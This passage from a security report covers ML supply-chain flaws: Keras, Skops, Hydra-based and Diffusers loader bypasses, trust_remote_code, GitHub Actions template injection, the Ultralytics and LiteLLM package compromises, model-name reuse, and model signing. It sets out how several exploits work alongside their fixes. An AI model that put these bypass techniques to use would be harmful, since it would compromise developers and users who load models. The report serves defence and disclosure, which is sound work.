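| Keras | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 | Let a file call Keras's own internal functions | Accepts only objects of Keras's saveable type; blocks some utilities |
| Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | Ignored safe mode for the older HDF5 format | Version 3.11.3 applies it there too |
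| Skops | CVE-2025-54413 | Checked an object's declared type, not the attribute it then accessed | Version 0.12.0 checks both and shows the attribute to the user |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54412 | Checked a module name and then ignored it | Version 0.12.0 requires the module that the loader really uses |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54886 | Switched silently to joblib for files that weren't ZIP archives | Version 0.13.0 needs explicit permission for pickle |

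All seven identifiers were public by 19 September 2025. Their CVSS scores run from 7.3 to 8.7.

The first two Keras flaws show why a list of trusted modules may be too coarse. In the original code, a model's configuration could name a function in Python's standard library that starts other programs. Keras imported it and checked only that it was a function. The mechanism Keras normally uses to pass values between layers then supplied the arguments. Safe mode didn't prevent this because it checked only for code stored inside Lambda layers.

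After version 3.9, the configuration could refer only to objects in a few trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers found an attack that used only those modules. A model file could call one internal Keras function to turn safe mode off, then another to load a second model with no protection. A researcher at the software company JFrog independently reported a related attack that downloaded files. The fix checks what kind of object each name refers to, instead of assuming that everything in a trusted module is harmless.

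For one type of entry in a model file, Skops joined a module name and a function name and checked the combination against its trusted list. It then discarded the module name and looked the function up in a different module, so an attacker could show the user a harmless-looking name and have Skops call something else. A reviewer could find this mismatch by listing which fields the check reads and which fields the next step uses.

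The HDF5 flaw led to a disagreement about what safe mode was for. A user could load an old-format file with `safe_mode=True` and get neither protection nor a warning, because Keras never passed the setting to the older loading routine. Google's open-source security team marked the flaw as infeasible to fix and told the researchers it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. The researchers then wrote to the Keras maintainers through GitHub, and the maintainers fixed it. Both responses are defensible, since passing the setting through stops an easy attack and Google's team had good reason to doubt that the mode could stop a determined attacker. But a maintainer who agrees with Google that safe mode isn't a security boundary should also reconsider its name.

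The researchers' survey suggests that the name matters. They showed loading code to 53 people who had loaded or shared models and asked how comfortable they would be running it. They did not tell participants that the study was about security.

| Setting | Average comfort, out of 10 | People worried about arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 |
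| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 |

The researchers recruited a small group through social media and direct contacts, so the exact figures won't hold for practitioners in general, but the change for Keras is large. People were more comfortable with the setting named "safe", which the researchers had just shown how to defeat, than with the one named after what it loads. Nearly half didn't mention code execution as a concern with `weights_only=False`, which lets a pickle call anything. The names alone may not explain the difference in comfort, because the researchers also told participants that the PyTorch option would require them to supply the model's definition separately.

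### Hydra and the metadata problem

A similar flaw affected libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple, although two of the three read weights only from safetensors. All three depend on Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta for setting up programs from configuration files. Hydra's `instantiate()` function finds the Python object named in a configuration's `_target_` field and calls it with the arguments in the configuration.

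The three libraries used this function to create objects from their own classes, such as part of a neural network. Unit 42 concluded that their developers had overlooked that the function will call any callable object, including Python's built-in functions for executing text as code. Anyone who could edit a model's metadata could therefore choose what code ran when another person loaded the model.

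| Library | Where the metadata was | Identifier | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building AI models | A settings file inside the `.nemo` archive | CVE-2025-23304 | Version 2.3.2 checks each target's name and what it leads to |
| Uni2TS, Salesforce's library for forecasting models | `config.json`, beside the safetensors file | CVE-2026-22584 | 31 July 2025: a list of permitted modules with strict validation |
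| FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | `config.json`, or the text notes in the safetensors header | None reported | June 2025: a list of permitted classes and a warning in the documentation |

Palo Alto Networks notified the vendors in April 2025. All three had fixes by January 2026, about nine months later, according to Unit 42's public analysis. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks using the flaws, though the NeMo flaw dates back to at least 2020 and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used the NeMo format.

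FlexTok is the clearest example of why a model isn't necessarily safe to load just because it uses a format known to be safe. The safetensors library correctly returned the header metadata as text, but FlexTok then decoded that text into a configuration and passed it to Hydra. A reviewer who checked only as far as the line that loads the safetensors file would have seen nothing wrong.

Hydra's developers responded with a warning in the documentation and a list of forbidden functions. Hydra checks for exact matches with the listed names before it imports anything, and Unit 42 showed that this check is easy to evade. Python modules import other modules, so the same dangerous function often has many names. For example, if a harmless package imports Python's operating-system tools, an attacker can also reach those tools through a name that begins with the package's name. Hydra's documentation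 acknowledges that the list is incomplete, and as of January 2026 the list had not appeared in a release.

NVIDIA's fix catches the aliases. NeMo first searches the whole configuration, including nested parts, for targets and checks that each name starts with an approved package. It then imports the object and checks where it comes from and whether it belongs to an expected class. An alias fails this second check because the object behind it still belongs to Python's operating-system module. Importing a module runs its start-up code before the second check, so the first check needs a short list of approved packages. For a library that creates objects from only a handful of classes, a fixed table mapping short names to permitted classes would be simpler.

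The problem probably extends beyond these projects. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of those libraries used Hydra in some way. It didn't report how many pass untrusted metadata to `instantiate()`. Maintainers of the libraries that use Hydra should first check whether theirs does.

### What trust_remote_code permits

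Model authors ship Python code for architectures that the standard libraries don't yet support. The `trust_remote_code` setting lets that code run with the user's privileges. Turning it on doesn't make the loader inspect or isolate the code. Siddiq and colleagues measured how many repositories on five platforms contain such code.

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
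|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | about 2.1 million |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | about 193,000 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | about 69,000 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The study counted a repository on the three large platforms as having custom code if it had a "custom code" tag or contained files with telltale names, such as those starting with `modeling_`. The figures therefore slightly overstate how often a model needs custom code to load. They still support keeping the setting off by default, because more than 98% of the repositories on Hugging Face don't need it. New architectures temporarily raise the numbers. In April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen 3, people created 4,898 repositories with custom code on Hugging Face, the highest monthly count in the study.

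The researchers traced which of the 128,487 Python files in these repositories could run during loading, and ran several automated code checkers on the 67,009 that could. Bandit, a checker for Python, raised at least one warning in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Semgrep, which searches for risky patterns, raised at least one in 4.6%.

These warnings are unconfirmed. Almost four fifths of Bandit's warnings on Hugging Face concerned `assert`, a rarely dangerous statement that checks assumptions. Bandit also reported thousands of hard-coded passwords, but its rule looks for variable names containing words such as "token". In a tokenizer, a token is normally a piece of text, so many of these reports are probably false alarms. Semgrep's results are more useful. Unsafe deserialization made up about 65% of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face, and it found 494 uses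 of `eval`, a function that executes text as code. Someone reviewing a repository before trusting it could start with those two patterns.

The platforms mostly leave users to decide whether to trust custom code. As of October 2025, none of the five isolated this code while it ran. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution, which is manageable with 16 repositories. PyTorch Hub asks users to confirm that they trust a repository, through its `trust_repo` setting.

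Many users don't understand what they are confirming. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 developer discussions and found that some people thought the setting only let the loader read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which means requesting one exact version of a repository. A careful user needs both, because someone who reads a repository's code and later loads the latest version may run code they have never seen.

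A loader's maintainers can make it stop with an error that names the Python file and the exact version, so that users can read the code before approving it. Developers in the same discussions also asked maintainers to add popular architectures to the libraries themselves, which takes time but removes the need for the setting.

### The Diffusers flaws of 2026

The setting doesn't protect users if the loader can run custom code without checking it. This happened in Diffusers, which people download about seven million times a month, according to *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026). A Diffusers model has several components, such as a text encoder and an image decoder, and a pipeline that runs them in order. The repository's author can supply a custom pipeline as a Python file.

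Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers ran the trust check for that file in one function and loaded the file in another. `download()` fetched the configuration and stopped if it found signs of custom code while `trust_remote_code` was off. Otherwise, it fetched the remaining files. `from_pretrained` then read the configuration again from disk, independently determined which Python file to use, and imported it without repeating the check.

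| Step | Before 0.38.0 | From 0.38.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the configuration | Fetch the configuration |
| 2 | **Check `trust_remote_code`** | Fetch the remaining files |
| 3 | Fetch the remaining files | Read the configuration and choose the Python file |
| 4 | Read the configuration again and choose the Python file | **Check `trust_remote_code`** |
| 5 | Import the file, which runs it | Import the file, which runs it |

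An attacker therefore needed the second function to find code that the first had missed. Researchers found five ways to do it.

CVE-2026-44827, with a CVSS score of 8.8, arose because the loading and checking functions in Diffusers handled a missing value differently. If the user doesn't name a custom pipeline, the value is `None`. The loading function inserted that value into a file name and looked for `None.py`. If an attacker had put a file of that name in the repository, Diffusers imported it. The checking function took `None` to mean there was no custom pipeline, so it didn't block the import. GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026) reproduces the advisory for this flaw. Maintainers can look for the same error wherever code builds a path from an optional value.

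CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration from the hub and then, in a separate request, everything else. Unless the user had pinned a revision, each request returned the newest version at that moment. If an attacker changed the repository between the two requests, the check ran on the harmless configuration and the loader used the hostile one. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds in local tests. An attacker can't reliably time the change for a chosen victim, and the attack fails if the files are already in the user's cache. But someone who controls a popular repository could switch the contents back and forth and compromise a fraction of its many downloaders. The score of 7.5 reflects the greater difficulty of the attack.

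CVE-2026-44513, also scored 8.8, covers three variants that a GitHub user named Vancir reported. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) explains them in similar terms:

- The user loads a model from one repository and a custom pipeline from another. The check searched the first repository's list of files, where the pipeline didn't appear.
- The user loads a model from a local folder and a pipeline from the hub. Diffusers had no need to download the model, so it never called the function that contained the check.
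- The local folder itself contains custom components. Diffusers again skipped the check and ran them.

The third variant is a common trap because programmers tend to assume that users trust whatever is on their own disk, but the folder may be an unpacked download or a copy from a colleague. The maintainers of Transformers have corrected the same assumption in their own library. SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* records the change, which requires permission to run custom text-generation code even from a local folder.

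The Diffusers maintainers moved the check into `get_cached_module_file`, which every custom Python file has to pass through, whether it comes from the hub, a mirror or the local disk. The check now runs directly before the import, so it applies however the loader found the file. If the maintainers had instead closed the five routes one at a time, by handling `None` correctly, searching the right list of files and so on, the two functions could still have differed in some sixth way.

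| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Zaban and Shani's company, Zafran, reports the `None.py` and timing flaws privately |
| 30 April | Hugging Face releases version 0.38.0 |
| 7 May | Advisories appear for CVE-2026-44827 and CVE-2026-44513 |
| 14 May | The CVE records for both appear |
| 20 May | CVE-2026-45804 appears, by Zafran's account |
| 27 July | Zafran publishes its technical analysis |

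The fix took six weeks, and users then had a week to install it before the first advisories appeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives a slightly different release date, 1 May. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) gives 15 July as the publication date for the timing flaw, eight weeks after the date in Zafran's timeline, so some automated tools may have flagged it late. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face came through dataset processing, not through these flaws.

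Diffusers needed further fixes after version 0.38.0. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Hugging Face's notes, shows that version 0.41.0, released on 6 October, selects one revision at the start of `from_pretrained`. The loader therefore no longer takes files from two different versions of a repository, which helps users who have deliberately turned `trust_remote_code` on. Three weeks later, version 0.42.1 fixed another way to bypass that setting. A model's configuration names a library and a class for each component, and the loader had been resolving the library name unsafely. Moving the check was still the right fix for the earlier flaws, but a loader that looks up code by names in a file also needs to control those names. As of late October, users should install 0.42.1 or later rather than the version given in the original advisories.

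Zaban and Shani also reported a related flaw in Transformers that affects people who have turned the setting on. The loader records the repository's exact version when it reads the configuration, but in some cases it doesn't pass that version to the function that fetches the Python code. A trusted model's author, or someone who has taken over the account, could add hostile code between those two steps. Transformers warns that it has downloaded a new file but still runs it. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the report. Until a fix is confirmed, users can pin the code's revision as well as the model's.

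### Coding rules

- Refuse pickle by default. Where old PyTorch files make it unavoidable, set `weights_only=True` and require version 2.6 or later, because CVE-2025-32434 defeated the setting in earlier versions.
- Never fall back to a less safe format without asking. Skops did this with joblib.
- Pass a security setting to every loading route, and raise an error if a route can't enforce it. Keras accepted `safe_mode=True` for HDF5 files and ignored it.
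- Let a file choose only from a fixed list of classes. If the loader must import by name, check the object it gets as well as the name, as NeMo now does.
- Make the check and the action read the same fields. In Skops, they didn't.
- Put the permission check directly before the import, in a function that no route can avoid. Diffusers has done this since version 0.38.0.
- Apply the same check to local folders as to downloads. Two of the Diffusers variants relied on the difference.
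- Settle on one exact revision at the start and use it for every file, including code. The timing flaw in Diffusers and the related flaw in Transformers both came from looking up the latest version twice.
- Name a protection after what it does. The survey participants trusted "safe mode" more than it deserved.

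## Reviewing contributions and protecting releases

A project with a carefully written loader can still distribute malware if someone tampers with the package after the maintainers have reviewed the source. Python projects usually publish through PyPI, the index from which `pip` installs software. A build pipeline, a set of automated jobs, handles most of this process by testing each change, packaging the code and publishing it. In a May scan reported in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, Nesbitt (2026) found workflow files for GitHub's automation service in about 152,000 source repositories behind PyPI packages. A workflow file specifies when a job starts, what it runs and which passwords it can use.

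| Step | Control | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider opens a pull request | Test it in a job with read-only access and no secrets | A stranger's code steals passwords or alters the project |
| A workflow handles the request's title or branch name | Pass the text as data, never as part of a command | The text runs as a command |
| A maintainer reviews the change | Require approval from a second maintainer before merging | One careless or hijacked account changes the code |
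| The pipeline fetches outside tools | Pin each tool to an exact commit or hash | A compromised tool enters the pipeline unnoticed |
| The pipeline builds the package | Build in a separate job without shared caches | Leftovers from an untrusted job enter the package |
| The pipeline publishes the package | Use a credential that expires within minutes | A stolen password works months later |
| Someone approves the release | Require a second person | One stolen account can publish alone |

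### Testing and reviewing an outsider's change

Testing a pull request means running a stranger's code, since the change may include the tests themselves. With GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` trigger, a job that tests code from an outsider's copy of the repository can't access the project's secrets or write to it. Another trigger, `pull_request_target`, gives the job secrets and write access. GitHub created it for chores such as labelling pull requests, but it is dangerous when the workflow also fetches and runs the outsider's code.

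*GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that GitHub's documentation has warned about this combination since 2021. In November 2024, an attacker exploited it with a malicious pull request to a project called SpotBugs and stole a maintainer's access token. The token also worked on a second project, reviewdog, and four months later the attacker used it to reach tj-actions, a set of components that many workflows share. That compromise exposed secrets from about 23,000 repositories.

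Text is a less obvious danger, because workflows often insert a pull request's title, its branch name or a comment into a shell command. GitHub fills in the text before the shell reads the command, so the shell runs anything in the text that looks like a command. This is called template injection. Maintainers can fix it with a small change to the workflow, storing the text in an environment variable and referring to that variable in the command. The shell then treats the text as data.

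By Nesbitt's count, the error accounts for 27 of the 49 published advisories on GitHub's workflow components. He scanned the repositories with zizmor, a free program that checks workflow files, and found the pattern in about 21,000 of them. Most were harmless, and only 1,396 inserted text that an attacker could control. In ten of those, the same job had both write access to the repository and a stored PyPI password. A maintainer with a long list of warnings can narrow it down the same way, by looking for dangerous combinations first.

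Attackers do exploit those combinations. In April 2026, someone using a two-day-old account commented on the repository of elementary-data, a Python data package, and a malicious version was on PyPI ten minutes later. Zizmor had flagged the exploited line in Nesbitt's scan three weeks earlier.

Limited permissions reduce the damage when another control fails. If a workflow doesn't specify its permissions, it inherits the repository's default. In repositories created before February 2023, that default includes permission to change the code. About two thirds of the repositories Nesbitt scanned had at least one workflow that didn't specify its permissions. Maintainers can set the permissions to none at the top of the file and then grant each job only what it needs. Zizmor reads only the workflow files, so it may flag a repository whose owner has already tightened the default in GitHub's settings.

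A person still has to read each change because automated checks can't determine whether it belongs in the project. GitHub can block any merge that a second maintainer hasn't approved. Workflow files need the most careful review because they determine what runs with access to the project's passwords. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) also advises projects not to accept compiled programs, archives or other files that a reviewer can't read. It cites the backdoor in the compression tool xz-utils, which an attacker hid in such a file. Model repositories can't follow that advice because reviewers can't read the weights, so maintainers have to use a program to compare versions.

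Reviewers increasingly receive AI-written code. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) recommend that projects publish rules for such contributions, but warn that nobody can reliably tell which ones are AI-written. The rules are therefore useful mainly for telling honest contributors what to submit, and reviewers should ask for the same evidence whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

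### From merged code to a published package

A pipeline downloads other people's code on every run. Workflows usually refer to a shared component by a version tag, and whoever controls the component's repository can move that tag to different code. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* points out that neither the tag's name nor the release page changes when this happens. A 40-character commit identifier, by contrast, always refers to the same code. Nesbitt found that 91% of the repositories that use third-party components had at least one that was not pinned to a commit identifier.

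Pinning a component doesn't pin everything it uses. The component can call another one by tag, and the workflow's author won't see it. cibuildwheel, a popular tool for building Python packages, downloads files from seven outside hosts as it runs and doesn't check their hashes. For ordinary Python dependencies, the equivalent of a pin is a lock file that records a hash for each package. The output of `pip freeze` isn't enough because it lists only names and versions.

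Separate jobs should build and publish the package, and neither should restore a cache, which is a saved copy of downloaded files that makes later jobs faster. If an untrusted job can write to the cache, an attacker can plant malicious files there for a trusted job to use.

Publishing a release requires a credential, traditionally a token that the project stores as a secret and that works until someone revokes it. PyPI's alternative, trusted publishing, needs no stored secret. GitHub gives the publishing job a signed statement of which repository and workflow it is running, PyPI checks the statement against the project's settings, and the job receives a credential that soon expires. Only 22% of the roughly 56,000 repositories that use the standard publishing component had switched to trusted publishing. In April 2026, an attacker used a leaked token to publish a malicious version of the training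 library lightning, which had not switched. Nothing was wrong with lightning's workflow, so trusted publishing alone would have stopped the attack.

Trusted publishing doesn't stop an attacker who can start the real publishing workflow, because the resulting credential is genuine. GitHub lets maintainers put the publishing job in a protected environment, where it waits for approval, and PyPI can reject releases from outside that environment. If someone other than the person who started the release must approve it, an attacker needs two accounts. A sole maintainer can't require a second person, but approving each release by hand still prevents an injected command from publishing unattended. Neither approval nor the credential's expiry helps if hostile code is running inside the publishing job, where it can take the credential from memory. That job should therefore do little more than receive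 the finished package and upload it.

### The Ultralytics compromise

In December 2024, the attack on the image-recognition library Ultralytics got through several of these controls.

The Ultralytics supply chain attack began with a template injection flaw in the workflow component that Ultralytics shares between its projects. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 14 August, and the maintainers fixed it the same day. Ten days later, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), a new version of the component reintroduced the flaw.

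On the evening of 4 December, an account named openimbot opened two pull requests, which Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* describes as strange-looking drafts. The attack was in the branch name, which contained shell commands. A code-formatting workflow ran automatically under `pull_request_target` and inserted the branch name into a Git command. The shell then downloaded and ran the attacker's script, which collected secrets and altered the Python package cache. Less than an hour after the second pull request, the project's publishing workflow restored that cache while building version 8.3.41.

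The resulting package contained XMRig, a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. The attacker had modified one function to download the miner and another to run it in the background. Four releases carried the malware.

| Version | Available on PyPI (UTC) | Duration | How it got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December 20:51 to 5 December 09:15 | About 12 hours | The project's own publishing workflow |
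| 8.3.42 | 5 December 12:47 to 13:47 | 1 hour | The same workflow |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December 01:41 to 10:08 | About 8½ hours | Direct upload with an old token |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December 02:27 to 10:09 | About 7½ hours | Direct upload with an old token |

Users could install a malicious version for a total of nearly 22 hours. The earliest public sign came within three hours, when someone complained to Google that Colab, its service for running Python in a browser, had blocked their account for mining. A developer filed the first report on Ultralytics's own issue tracker at 05:34 the next morning, after noticing that the PyPI package differed from the code on GitHub. Another user reported a processor running at 100%. The miner was conspicuous because it used so much computing power, but ReversingLabs observes that an attacker with the same access could have planted a backdoor or a remote-control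 program instead.

The maintainers removed 8.3.41 and released 8.3.42 to fix the problem, but the pipeline was still compromised and the new version also contained the miner. Anyone who upgraded promptly installed the malware again. The maintainers then removed 8.3.42 too, and the founder, Glenn Jocher, announced a clean 8.3.43, a full security audit and unspecified safeguards in a statement that Digitpatrox reproduces. Ultralytics banned the attacker's account. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reports that the company apparently paused automatic deployments as well.

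Ultralytics' workflow could still read an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked. The project had already switched to trusted publishing, and PyPI suggests the token was left over from before then. On 7 December the attacker used it to upload two more versions without touching GitHub. After a compromise, maintainers have to replace every long-lived secret the pipeline could reach, including those they think they no longer use, before they publish anything.

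It is less clear what Ultralytics changed permanently. Ultralytics says it now uses automated code analysis, alerts about vulnerable dependencies and scanning for exposed passwords, but it doesn't say when it introduced them. The alerts and password scanning address different problems from the shared cache and the forgotten token.

Reviewing the source couldn't have caught the miner because it was never in the source. The job that ran the attacker's commands started when the pull request opened, before any maintainer had to decide anything. A reviewer would have examined the changed files, but the attack was in the branch name. The malicious code then entered the package through the cache, so someone who read every line of the tagged release on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. The last two versions had no corresponding activity in the repository. The developer at 05:34 caught the malicious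 code by comparing the package with the source. A maintainer can make the same comparison before each release by building the package again on a clean machine.

Investigators could reconstruct the attacker's route because trusted publishing leaves a signed record of the workflow and commit that produced each package. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had genuine records, which pointed to the build process, while the later two had none. Nesbitt writes that the attacker uploaded the first two versions with a stored token as well, but PyPI's account is more reliable because PyPI holds the publishing records.

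### LiteLLM and the attacks of 2026

Attacks of this kind have become much more frequent. Nesbitt lists six that ended with malicious packages on PyPI, five of them between March and May 2026. In the best documented of these, the attackers got into LiteLLM, a model-interface program, through a security tool.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. In March 2026, attackers who had stolen credentials from Trivy's pipeline moved 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give three reasons why the attack reached them: they hadn't pinned Trivy, every step of their pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held permanent passwords for publishing. As they understand it, the compromised scanner read those passwords during a routine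 scan. They had hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to confirm the source.

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both contained code that collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. The later version also included a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, this file accidentally started an ever-growing number of processes and crashed a machine at FutureSearch, whose researchers then investigated and discovered the attack.

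LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and reports more than 119,000 downloads. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or fewer than 70,000 times in 40 minutes across all versions, so PyPI's longer figure is far more plausible. PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Users with pinned versions were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, because its build pins its dependencies.

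The litellm case adds three lessons to those from Ultralytics. Security scanners need the same restrictions as any other outside code, although maintainers tend to give them wide access because they have to inspect everything. Stolen credentials also spread the attack, since the malware runs on developers' machines and some of those developers publish packages of their own. A public issue tracker can also fail during an attack. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account closed the GitHub issue about the malware and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. PyPI's reporting button still worked, and 13 users used it.

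LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their credentials and paused releases until 30 March. They compared earlier releases with the matching commits on GitHub, found the releases clean and published their hashes. The new pipeline runs tests, security scans and publishing in isolated environments. The maintainers also pinned their GitHub components, added zizmor, moved towards trusted publishing and began signing their Docker images.

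Users can protect themselves from such short-lived releases with a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages less than, say, three days old. PyPI recommends this but cautions that it also delays security fixes, so users need a way to exempt them. Cooldowns also depend on someone else installing the new version and noticing the problem.

The cause of a later attack is less clear. In May, attackers published malicious versions of the French AI company Mistral's Python and JavaScript packages, and these versions stayed up for about three hours. Nesbitt attributes the compromise to a poisoned cache and a stolen publishing credential. Mistral (2026) instead reports that its investigation found an affected developer device. If Mistral is right, the controls on pull requests would have made little difference.

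Publicity about attacks improves maintainers' habits, but not for long. In Nesbitt's repeated scans of PyPI's most important packages, the number of warnings fell by roughly 15% in April 2026, after news of the Trivy attack and others, and then stopped falling. A check such as zizmor works better when code can't be merged without passing it, because it then doesn't depend on maintainers remembering the last attack.

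### Conversion bots and abandoned names on model hubs

Hugging Face encourages authors to replace pickle files with safetensors, and built a service to convert the files. A user could enter the name of any public model repository, even one they didn't own, and the service would download the PyTorch file, convert it and open a pull request from an official account, SFconvertbot.

In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model could take over the service that converts models to the safer Safetensors format. The service opened submitted files with unrestricted `torch.load()`, which allowed a model to run code on the service's machine. That code could read the access token of the service's bot from an environment variable and send it to an attacker over the internet. With the token, the attacker could have sent pull requests under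 the bot's name to every repository on the hub.

The service checked that the converted file was within 1% of the original's size, but HiddenLayer's researchers got past this because their code ran before the check and could replace it. On their own similar test service, they found that changes to the running program survived a page refresh, which suggests that an attacker could have altered every model that later users submitted. They confirmed that their code ran on the real service, but they didn't take the token.

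Model owners had little chance of noticing a bad conversion. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. Google had merged the bot's change to an image model with 3.8 million monthly downloads but rejected someone else's edit to the README. A reviewer could read the README edit but not the bot's change. HiddenLayer found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness.

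HiddenLayer told Hugging Face before publishing so that Hugging Face could add safeguards or close the service, but it doesn't report what Hugging Face changed. A sound fix would convert each model on an isolated machine, as with any old pickle file, and erase that machine afterward. A different machine, which holds the token, would check that the output is a valid safetensors file and open the pull request without reading the pickle. Model owners can check the result by loading the old file with a restricted loader and comparing every tensor with its counterpart in the new file. Changing the format shouldn't change the numbers, so any difference needs an explanation.

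Attackers can also take over a model's name. Code usually requests a model by its author and title, such as `DentalAI/toothfAIry`, an example Unit 42 invented. If DentalAI deletes its account, Hugging Face makes the name available again, and anyone can register it and upload a different model under the same title. Programs that still use the old name then download the new owner's files. Unit 42 calls this Model Namespace Reuse. Unlike impersonation, which relies on people mistaking a lookalike repository for a well-known model, it uses the original model's exact name.

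Transfers are harder to notice than deletions, which at least cause errors until someone registers the old name. Suppose another company buys DentalAI and moves its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so existing programs keep working and nobody updates them. If the company then deletes the old account, a stranger can register its name and upload a model under the old model's name. Those programs will then load the stranger's model instead of being redirected.

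Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offer Hugging Face models. On each platform, the researchers found models whose authors had deleted their accounts, and then they registered one of the account names and uploaded a model with a payload. When they deployed it, they gained access to the machine that ran it, though on Google's platform this was a container with limited permissions. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source repositories, including some popular ones. After Unit 42's report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without owners and blocking their deployment. The underlying problem remained when Unit 42 published its findings that September.

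Model owners can prevent the attack by keeping an old account after a transfer, even if it is empty. Users can set `revision` to a full commit identifier. A stranger's new repository won't contain that commit, so the load fails instead of fetching the wrong model. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends keeping a checked copy of the model in storage the organisation controls. Maintainers should also search default settings, example notebooks and comments for model names, since people copy from them.

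### Signing a model

A commit identifier fixes which files a user gets, but the user still has to learn the right identifier from somewhere. A digital signature ties the files to a publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced. The format followed in June, in Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Signing and checking a model works as follows:

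1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, including the configuration, tokenizer and any code as well as the weights. A hash is a short value that changes if even one byte of the file changes.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list.
3. It signs the list with the publisher's private key and saves the list and signature in a separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
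4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
5. It computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the list. If anything differs, the user shouldn't load the model.

A model may have hundreds of files, so signing one list of them is practical. It also prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with a different chat template. The check has to cover everything the loader will read, because the signature gives no protection against an extra Python file that isn't on the list.

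Publishers can sign a model with an ordinary key pair, a company certificate or Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an existing online identity and leaves them no permanent key to guard. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users verify a Sigstore signature by specifying the identity they expect and the provider that vouches for it. Without this check, a malicious model could pass verification, because an attacker can validly sign it under their own name.

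A checksum, a published hash with no signature, is weaker than a signature because someone who can replace the model on a server can often replace the checksum too. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software compares checksums automatically after a download, but customers have to check the signature themselves.

NVIDIA, the clearest adopter, has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the signing format is also part of Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Neither source reports how many users check the signatures.

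A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or identity signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the files are harmless. A publisher can sign a model without knowing that its training data contained a backdoor, or sign a package after malware has entered the build. The first two malicious Ultralytics releases had authentic signed records from the project's real workflow, so checking them would have given users false confidence in releases that contained the miner. The same check would have exposed the later two, which had no such records.

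A signature also covers only the files its publisher made. When someone converts a signed model to GGUF, the bytes change and the original signature no longer applies. Whoever converted the model can sign the new file, but that signature identifies only who converted it. To establish that the weights came from the original model, a user has to repeat the conversion from the signed files with the same software and settings and compare the results.

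## Scanning uploaded model files

A scanner checks a model's files for harmful content before anyone loads them. A signature can't rule out such content. Most work on model scanners concerns the pickle format, because its danger lies in stored instructions that a scanner can read without running them.

Pickle is still common in new models. In October 2026, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

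### Judging a pickle file without loading it

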